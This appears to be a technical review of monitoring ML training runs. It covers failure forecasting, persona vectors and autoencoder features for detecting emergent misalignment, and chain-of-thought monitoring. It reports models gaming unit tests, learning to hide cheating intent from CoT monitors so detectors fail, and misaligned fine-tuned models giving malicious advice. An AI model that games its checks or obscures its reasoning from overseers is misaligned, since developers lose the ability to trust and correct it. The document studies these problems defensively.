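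Another experiment compares explaining a finished run with predicting an unfinished one. The researchers showed the models two complete curves and two groups of settings, and asked which settings had produced which curve. The five best models were right 82% to 86% of the time. The researchers then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to forecast each curve from its first 20% under each group of settings, and chose the pairing whose forecasts were closer to the real curves. These pairings were correct 49% and 47% of the time, about the same as chance. A model that convincingly explains why a run failed may therefore not have been able to predict the failure.

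Text did help when it named a specific difference between runs. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, and in half of them a code change froze part of the model from step 150, after the part of the curve that the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs, whereas picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured rise was 0.116. A language model may thus be more useful for judging a known change to a run than for noticing an unknown fault.

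A TrainCheck alarm comes with the rule that triggered it, so developers could dismiss false alarms quickly. A language model produces an explanation alongside a probability, but an engineer cannot directly check that the stated reason produced the probability. The alarm therefore remains opaque even when the explanation is clear and correct. This is also a concern when language models review agents' actions, although there the reviewer can at least quote the action it flags.

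### One score from three signals

Another way to handle several weak signals is to merge them into one number. Fatima (2025), in *A Proactive Reliability Metric for Detecting Failures in Large Language Model Training*, does this with a score called the R-Metric:

*R* = 0.10*h* + 0.45*g* + 0.70*v*

Here *h* comes from the number of hardware errors per hour, *g* from how much the gradient norms differ between GPUs at the same step, and *v* from the distance between the current loss on held-out data and its average over the previous ten readings. The monitor raises an alarm when *R* exceeds 0.57.

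The three readings have different units, so the monitor converts each one to its rank among the last 100 steps. It then smooths the rank over time and passes it through an S-shaped function that maps a middle rank to 0.5.

Merging the signals gives an engineer one threshold to watch instead of three, and it can catch a problem that shows up weakly in several places. In a simulated data-loading slowdown, hardware events and gradient differences rose together, and Fatima reports an alarm 220 steps before the failure that neither signal would have raised alone. With the published weights, those two signals contribute at most 0.55 together, so the held-out loss must have supplied the rest of the combined score.

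The score also doesn't show which signal contributed most to it, which an engineer needs to know. If *h* is 0.20, then *g* = 0.86 and *v* = 0.25 give a score of 0.582, and so do *g* = 0.30 and *v* = 0.61. Most of the first score comes from GPUs whose gradients disagree, and most of the second comes from the held-out loss, so the two cases call for different investigations.

Other information is lost before the signals are added. A reading slightly above all of the previous 100 gets the same rank as one a thousand times higher. Because *v* uses the absolute distance from the average, a sudden improvement in the held-out loss raises the score as much as a sudden deterioration.

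A more basic problem is that the weights add up to 1.25. When all three signals are at a middling level of 0.5, *R* is 0.625, which is already above the alarm threshold. A monitor that followed the published formula exactly would therefore raise alarms during much of a healthy run. Fatima reports alarms on only 0.6% of readings, so the software she tested must have worked differently. In a table meant to show that the exact weights don't matter, the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and the metric is listed as detecting none of the faults.

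Fatima reports that in tests on four models with 600 million to 1 billion parameters, the R-Metric caught every injected fault, usually about 260 steps before the failure, while the other methods caught none. She reports the same 260-step lead for a sudden rise in the learning rate, which she lists among faults that crash the run immediately. If the crash was immediate, the alarm came at step 40, but she didn't inject the fault until step 300.

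The published code also makes some faults too easy to find. To simulate corrupted data, the main injection function multiplies the loss by 5 to 20 and rescales the gradient norms, which are among the monitor's inputs. It doesn't change the data itself. The best eligible monitor caught 41% of the real failures that Zhao and colleagues collected. Fatima says the main limitation of her work is its reliance on simulated faults and a few historical logs.

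Showing the three components next to the merged score would remove much of the disadvantage. Fatima does this in her case studies. In one simulation, the router of a mixture-of-experts model began sending most of the data to a few experts. The loss stayed normal and the run finished, but the gradient component jumped to its maximum. The jump gave an engineer a reason to compare the GPUs that the merged score alone would not have given.

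## Persona vectors and sparse features: naming what has changed inside a model

The failed runs in TEA LEAVES left traces in their logs. A run can also finish with healthy curves and produce a model that behaves badly, and detecting that requires measuring what the model has learned. Several groups have built internal measurements with everyday names, such as "harmlessness" or "toxic persona". Research in 2022 and 2023 on induction heads (parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern) and grokking (a network's late switch from memorising to generalising) spread the idea that internal measurements can reveal changes that don't appear in the loss.

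### Bad car advice and bank robbery

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They named this effect, where training on narrow bad data makes a model behave worse in unrelated areas, emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot in a dataset. Reinforcement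 learning that rewarded inaccurate answers also made a reasoning model misaligned.

An engineer could not detect this from the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character during pre-training, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss. If they are right, the loss falls partly because the model is becoming more malicious.

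The most readable signal comes from questioning the model at each checkpoint and grading its answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) did this every five steps while fine-tuning models on insecure code for 40 steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint typically came between steps 8 and 24. On average the model had already learned 93% of the task by then, so an engineer could have stopped there and lost little. But generating and grading answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and the test covers only the behaviour that its questions bring out. An internal measurement is useful if it takes less compute, gives an earlier warning or detects something the questions don't reveal.

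### A direction for a trait

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a method for measuring a chosen trait in a model's activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works:

1. Write instructions that call for the trait, such as evil, and instructions that call for its opposite.
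2. Have the model respond to the same prompts under both sets of instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 responses per persona.
3. Have a second model score each response for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
4. At one layer of the model, average the activations over the words of the remaining responses, separately for the two sets.
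5. Subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector:

*v* = *h̄*⁺ − *h̄*⁻

Here *h̄*⁺ is the average activation in responses that show the trait, and *h̄*⁻ is the average in responses that show the opposite. Anything the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, mostly cancels out. The vector has thousands of entries, one for each activation in the layer, and points from one kind of response towards the other.

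To follow a trait during fine-tuning, an engineer can measure how far the model's average activation has moved along the trait's persona vector. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the vector, scaled to length 1, was (0.6, 0.8). An average activation of (10, 5) before fine-tuning gives a reading of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. If the average is (9, 8) afterwards, the reading is 11.8, so the average activation has moved 1.8 units towards the trait.

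Researchers can also test whether the direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes, or subtracting it. Adding the vector should make the model show the trait, and subtracting it should suppress the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues' vectors both predicted and controlled the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. The steering result matters for readability because it links the reading's name to the model's behaviour.

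### Seven readings at each checkpoint

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build an alarm and counted its errors. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted a direction for each trait from the original model and kept those directions fixed.

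Every ten steps of fine-tuning, the monitor ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, recorded its activations at the end of each prompt and calculated how far the average activation had moved in each of the seven directions. The model doesn't have to write any answers, so this takes much less compute than a behavioural test. A random forest then converted the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm when that rate exceeded 6%.

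The team calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the models' real answers. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were over the 6% limit. The monitor missed 1.8% of those, or about four, and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the other 251, or about five. Its AUROC was 0.989. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint where the behavioural test crossed the limit. An alarm at the same checkpoint gives no advance warning, but the monitor still needs fewer resources than the behavioural test it replaces.

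These figures are better than a developer should expect in practice. One of the three test datasets failed to cause misalignment in these models and barely moved them, and its 12 runs presumably supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. Dangerous checkpoints would also be much rarer in ordinary work. If they made up 1% of checkpoints, only about one alarm in three would be real. That would be acceptable if each alarm triggered a full behavioural test, as Nghiem and colleagues recommend.

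The names of the seven traits are less informative than they seem. Most of the movement was along a single axis, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In two of the four models, harmless training on school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only not as far, so an engineer who saw this movement would naturally suspect misalignment in both cases. Distance along the axis isn't a reliable sign of misalignment either. Two runs of the same Llama model ended equally far along it, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

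The forest could tell such runs apart by using all seven readings together. This makes the alarm a hybrid, because a person can understand each measurement but the threshold comes from a learned function that is hard to check.

The team warns that a change of architecture, training method or run length may require a new calibration. Their main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they updated all the weights instead, the distance reached its full size by step 10, so it no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

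### A dictionary with two million entries

A persona vector requires someone to choose the trait first. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token and *b* is a constant. Each entry *i*, called a feature or latent, has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ and a strength *a*ᵢ that depends on the token. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Because the network can use only a few entries at a time, researchers hope each one will represent something recognisable.

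Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The autoencoder's dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active for any token. They used the autoencoder to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

The researchers ran 44 test prompts through both versions of the model and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They kept 1,000 candidates, steered the original model with each one, and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from misaligned models improved their behavior.

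They labelled the features only after that, when they and another language model, o3, read the web pages and chat logs in which each feature was strongest. Feature 10, numbered for having the tenth-largest rise, was strongest in the speech of morally dubious characters and in jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that told the model to play a character. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

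In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in four open-weight models and found similar features. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant fell. They traced the harmful features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

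### A rise at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues then varied the share of bad answers in a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples. The toxic persona feature rose substantially with only 5% bad answers, both for insecure code and for subtly wrong health advice, while the behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

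These were separate runs with different mixtures, so they don't show whether the feature rises earlier than the behavioural test within a run. They show only that it responds to a smaller amount of bad data. It is also unclear whether an alarm at 5% would be false. The model had passed its behavioural test, but the data contained 300 bad examples that an engineer would have been right to look for.

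Models trained to cheat on programming tests provide better evidence that the toxic persona feature can give a real warning. They scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in GPT-4o after this training than in a version trained without cheating. Other tests confirmed that the cheating model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

The feature also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one, but this is less impressive because the team had selected the feature by studying nine of the misaligned models. They acknowledge that they knew what misconduct to look for, that it was easy to elicit and that the fine-tuning was brief.

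In one harder test, Wang and colleagues ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. An engineer could read 100 labels in an afternoon but would also have to decide which changes mattered, and Wang and colleagues didn't test that step without the prompts.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about internal signatures in general. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned a 14-billion-parameter model by training it alternately on bad and good financial advice. Earlier work had reported that the direction of the added weights turns suddenly when misalignment begins. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but not in later phases. The signal they tested is different from persona features,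 and they tested it mainly on one model and one dataset.

They also found a flaw in their behavioural results. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then resist further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the recovered model could become misaligned again. Flaws of this kind will carry over to any internal monitor calibrated on behavioural scores.

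### A plain probe against labelled features

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether labelled features can compete with a plain probe at detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The plain probe was linear, so it multiplied each activation in a layer by a learned weight and added up the results. Such a probe has thousands of weights, and its only label is the property it was trained to detect.

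The rival detectors used one or a few features of a sparse autoencoder. The team expected these to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with kinds of jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless prompts that weren't in the training data.

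| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC above 0.999 |
| Best single feature | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's rewritten activations | About 0.002 lower than the linear probe | 0.048 lower than the linear probe |

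The linear probe won most clearly on the new kinds of prompt, where the team had expected it to lose. The last row helps explain this result, because the probe there used the autoencoder's approximate version of the activations, which was missing some of the information about harmful intent. On new kinds of prompt, that probe misranked roughly one pair in 20, while the probe on the original activations misranked fewer than one in 1,000. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed about half the gap between the best single feature and the linear probe.

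*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper from the same year, found a similar pattern across many datasets. Features occasionally beat the simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a combination of those methods did not consistently improve results.

The labelled features did help to expose a fault in the data. In an early version of the DeepMind test, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless collection contained questions. A probe trained on those prompts could have learned that instructions are more dangerous than questions, and nobody would have noticed from its score. The team removed this and other differences in format before running the final comparison, so the probe's excellent result depends partly on the readable features having exposed the fault. They think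 they could have found it in another way, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar success at finding such faults with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a plain probe scores highest.

### What the critics disputed

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment didn't test whether sparse autoencoders find real concepts. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a detector generalise, because there is no strong reason to expect a detector that uses few concepts to beat one that uses many. He would have preferred a test in which people read the feature labels and decide which features the detector may use. Such a test would be closer to how an engineer would benefit from readable features.

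A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probe result was only one reason for their pessimism. Other attempts to use the features had also failed, and the few successes seemed contrived. The team member added that if features were as good as people had hoped, they should at least have come close on a task as important as detecting harmful intent.

Another commenter called the contest unfair because the researchers had supplied the concept and thousands of labelled examples of it, which is what a linear probe is designed for. The model might use a slightly different concept, and a feature could describe the model's concept accurately while matching the researchers' labels less well. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse. This seems the strongest objection for training runs, where the aim is to find out how the model has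 changed, not how well its concepts match a dataset.

The DeepMind result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues could not have trained a probe to find the "toxic persona", because nobody had labelled examples of it before they compared the two versions of GPT-4o. Once they had found it, a probe trained on examples might well have been better at detecting it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* does not rule out using sparse autoencoders for this kind of discovery, and suggests that some future form of them may be useful for monitoring even if current ones aren't.

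The result does not show that every readable measurement is worse than a probe. A persona vector and a linear probe are both directions in activation space, but a persona vector is the difference between two averages, while a probe's weights come from fitting a classifier. One commenter reported that differences between averages work well for both classifying and steering. Nghiem and colleagues found that their seven trait directions detected misaligned checkpoints better than features from a sparse autoencoder did. In these tests, the loss of accuracy came from the autoencoder's dictionary, not from the measurements having names.

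### Labels that fit loosely

A feature's label summarises the texts that activate it most strongly. It may not describe the weaker activations, which Smith and colleagues say often don't seem interpretable. Even the toxic persona label fits imperfectly, since the vocabulary tokens closest to the feature include "/car" and "allot" as well as "killing" and "assault".

Some labels would mislead whoever receives the alarm. Wang and colleagues describe one of their ten features as miscellaneous fiction and narration, and another as first-person narrative. Both can push GPT-4o towards misalignment. An engineer who read that a model's "first-person narrative" feature had risen would probably ignore it. To recognise the rise as a warning, the engineer would need the result of the steering test, which shows what a feature does to behaviour.

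Persona vectors can also mislead because each is named after the instructions used to produce the responses, but any other consistent difference between the two sets, such as tone or length, becomes part of the vector too. The vectors for related traits also overlap. In Nghiem and colleagues' models, the cosine between a desirable trait and an undesirable one was between −0.20 and −0.45. At −0.45, a model that moved one unit purely towards power-seeking would also show a drop of 0.45 in harmlessness, and the engineer would see this single change as two symptoms.

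### Traits that nobody tracked

Monitoring a fixed list of traits can't reveal a problem that isn't on the list. One remedy is a longer list, such as the 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). But more readings mean more false alarms. If each of 53 independent alarms went off on 2% of healthy checkpoints, about two-thirds of healthy checkpoints would set off at least one. Training a single classifier on all the readings avoids this, but its alarms are harder to explain.

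A feature chosen to detect one problem may also miss another. Wang and colleagues found that an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with ordinary problems. It scored 7% on the misalignment test before further training, and fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the score to as much as three times that. But the toxic persona feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data.

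When the team repeated their comparison on the model that had learned to cheat, they found two features that were not among the original ten, one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. A monitor restricted to those ten would have caught the cheating model only through the general rise in the toxic persona, and would not have shown that deception was the problem.

The behavioural scores used to check internal monitors have the same weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave quite differently, and that one behaviour can shift a lot even when the overall rate is low. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment also varies across test questions. Nghiem and colleagues trained their monitor to predict a single overall rate, so it could count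 as accurate while missing a change that doesn't show up in that rate.

### When the direction turns

A persona vector describes one model at one point in training. Fine-tuning usually changes the model little enough for the vector to remain useful, but pre-training changes it a great deal. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. This worked from about 0.22% of the way through pre-training, although the humour vector was still barely effective at the end.

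The first vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. If an engineer kept an early vector and the model later moved ten units along the final direction, the reading would rise by only three. The early vectors could still steer the finished model, so a vector that works for steering may still be inaccurate for measurement.

Extracting a new vector at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but if the sycophancy reading then goes up, the engineer can't immediately tell whether the model has changed or the vector that defines sycophancy has. Measuring the same checkpoint with both the old and new vectors would separate the two, but would require twice as many readings.

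Sparse autoencoder features are even harder to track across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the last step in a small model, Pythia-160M, where a matrix converts activations into scores for each possible token. An autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Training a separate autoencoder for each of 32 checkpoints gave a better fit, but feature 10 at one checkpoint had no connection with feature 10 at the next. A single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints kept the numbering consistent, but it needed extra parameters for each checkpoint. Because the checkpoints must already exist, this method is better suited to studying a finished run than to monitoring a live one.

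*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, then matches features between consecutive checkpoints. It records how strongly every feature responds to the same set of texts and pairs the features whose responses are most alike. An engineer could do this during a run, since it needs only the latest two checkpoints. But a mistake in one match carries over to all the later ones. If each match were right 99% of the time, a label passed along 50 times would still belong to the original feature in only about 60% of cases. Someone would have to reread the texts that activate a feature most strongly from time to time to check that a label such as "toxic persona" still fits.

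## Reading a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model often produces a chain of thought in ordinary language, which is easier to interpret than a feature label such as "toxic persona". When the model cheats, it often writes its plan there. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) quote phrases such as "Let's hack". In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported how much this text helps a monitor and how the text changes when training penalises what the monitor finds.

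### Cheating on coding tasks

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model of the same class as OpenAI's o3-mini while it trained on programming tasks. The model was an agent that could read and edit a software project's files and run programs. It received a reward when the code passed unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a function gives the right results.

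During training, the model found two loopholes that worked across many tasks. One ended the test program early with a code that signals success, so no test could fail. The other made the testing software skip the tests. Both raised the reward, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was getting better at programming.

The team used an older and weaker model, GPT-4o, as the monitor. Its recall was 60% when it received only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also received the chain of thought.

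Cheating is easier to recognise from the chain of thought than from the code alone, because the chain of thought often includes the code's purpose. Many honest programs also exit early or skip a test, so someone who sees only the code has to know how the test software works to spot a cheat. GPT-4o's verdict comes from a learned function, but an engineer can check it against the incriminating sentence in the log and the code that follows. This makes the alarm more readable than the alarms that language models raised in TEA LEAVES.

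### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

An engineer who has a good monitor for cheating will also want to use it to stop the cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this by training two agents. The baseline agent received the ordinary reward. The other received the same reward, minus a penalty whenever GPT-4o judged that its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat.

After a little training, the penalised agent solved more tasks properly and cheated less. After more training, it still cheated significantly, and the monitor missed most of the cheating because the agent had learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its chain of thought.

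The arithmetic of the reward explains both results. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting cheating in code generation, writes a penalised reward as

reward = *R* − λψ

Here *R* is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 10 and invented detector scores, four attempts at a task would earn the following rewards:

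| Attempt | *R* | ψ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the detector notices | 1 | 0.90 | −8.0 |
| Honest, but fails the tests | 0 | 0.02 | −0.2 |
| Honest, and passes the tests | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Cheats, and the detector misses it | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

At first, nearly all cheating falls in the top row, so the penalty pushes the model towards honest work. But the last two rows earn the same reward, so training strengthens both equally. If honest solutions are hard to find, undetected cheating may be the easier way to get the 0.8 reward.

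The chain of thought is still readable after such training, but it no longer reflects what the agent does, and rereading it more carefully won't reveal that. Before the penalty, a chain of thought that didn't mention cheating was decent evidence of honest work. It is weak evidence afterwards, because the reward favours such text whether or not the agent cheats. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, leaving out the highest-loss tokens made the loss curve misleading in a similar way.

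*HACKTRACE* describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a penalty from a simple text detector. In 120-step runs with a penalty, 16–17% of attempts were honest solutions that also passed hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without one. By step 240, however, the detector's AUROC on the model's passing attempts had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually ranked an honest attempt as more suspicious than a cheating one. Cheating was back to 46% of the passing attempts. A second detector that was not part of the reward still flagged 96% of the cheats.

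The collapse isn't inevitable within a run. Another text detector in *HACKTRACE*, which used a broader set of features, kept working as a penalty for all 240 steps, with an AUROC of 0.98, and only 1.2% of attempts involved cheating. The team gets no warning when a detector stops working, which is the greater concern. Without the second detector, the team would have seen a falling penalty in both cases.

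Opaque detectors can fail in the same way. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems with a loophole and penalised whatever a monitor flagged. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitor was either a language model that read the answers or a probe on the activations. With either monitor, most runs ended with the model cheating.

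For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes by flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to learn. With the 90% monitor, an attempt to cheat earned 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward.

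### The case for preserving the signal

The March 2025 result led many researchers to conclude that developers should protect the chain of thought from training pressure. Korbak and colleagues, about 40 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argued for this a few months later. They gave two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour.

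The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 60 layers can carry out at most about 60 sequential steps before it writes a token. To build further on a result from the late layers, it has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom of the stack. Long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language.

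The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even when they do not need to. This reveals additional misbehaviour, but it is less dependable, because training can remove the habit without making the model less capable.

The argument from necessity covers only tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would require long planning, but they leave open whether all of them would. Even on a hard task, the text might include only the harmless part of the reasoning.

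They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding how to train and release a model. If monitorability declines during a run, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint, as one might after a loss spike in pre-training. They would still consider it reasonable to supervise the reasoning directly if that made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

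### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) turned the first of these requests into 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In the second, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In the third, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

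In its simplest form, the score, called g-mean², multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with 90% recall that leaves 95% of harmless cases unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used extra computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

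OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs. On average, it rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is the best evidence that ordinary training on results, with no penalty on the reasoning, can preserve monitorability, but it comes from only two runs. Monitorability fell, however, on some tasks where the models could manage with less reasoning and their chains of thought became shorter.

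In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) split monitorability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. The Google DeepMind team found both to be high in several leading models on difficult problems. The distinction is useful because a chain of thought can stay legible after it loses coverage, and a reader can't detect that loss from the text alone.

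### Reasoning about one goal and pursuing another

Critics of this approach object that the written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produces the answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) show how the reasoning can fail to reflect that computation even when the reward depends only on the final output. They trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, and control models with a reward that matched the instructions.

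| Task | What the instructions asked for | What the faulty reward paid for | Share of outputs that hacked | Monitorability (g-mean²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | Fair scores for two answers that people liked equally | Favouring the answer from Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | A program that passes all tests | Passing some tests and failing at least one | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

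The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the task and the chain of thought but not the output, and it flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the length task, models wrote answers up to three times over the limit after reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. Their reasoning was readable and relevant to the instructions, but it did not predict the answer. A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained some clue, such as a long list of topics to cover.

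This result is limited evidence about serious misbehaviour, for two reasons. A monitor that saw the outputs could have counted the words, so the failure is specific to monitors that read only the reasoning. And a model doesn't need a plan to write too much or to favour Gemini, so the argument from necessity never applied to those tasks. The coding task is less reassuring. Writing a program that passes some tests and fails others seems to require some thought, yet in some runs the chain of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code" while the hacking continued.

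Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy. They save outputs and their rewards throughout a run, then ask a language model to compare them and describe what the reward seems to favour. In a second run, they add this description to half of the prompts and train the model to produce the resulting reasoning without it. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%. For an engineer, the description may be more useful than the second run. One description was that the reward favours answers over the 1,351-word limit. This identifies the fault in the reward, and anyone can check it against the logged scores. The engineer could then correct the reward instead of training a model to explain how it exploits the fault.

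*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general approach, which strengthens the statistical connection between the chain of thought and the output after other training has finished. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. Such training still optimises the reasoning, so an independent test would have to confirm that the connection is real.

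### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

OpenAI's main protection is a rule that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. A grader is a language model that scores the record of an attempt, and that score feeds into the reward. A monitor may still read the reasoning and alert a person, but its output is kept out of the reward so that training does not directly reward the model for changing what the monitor reads.

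Training can still put indirect pressure on the written reasoning. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too. A length limit can remove informative steps. Korbak and colleagues add that even using a monitor to find and close loopholes may favour, over many runs, models whose cheating the monitor misses.

The rule has proved hard to follow. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought by mistake during the training of several models, including in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered the mistake with a new system that scans training runs for it. OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage, because graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI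 also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and found no difference in its monitorability score.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft of the disclosure, mostly agrees in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, this would involve only 15 in every million attempts overall. That is too few to noticeably change an average score, but training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%.

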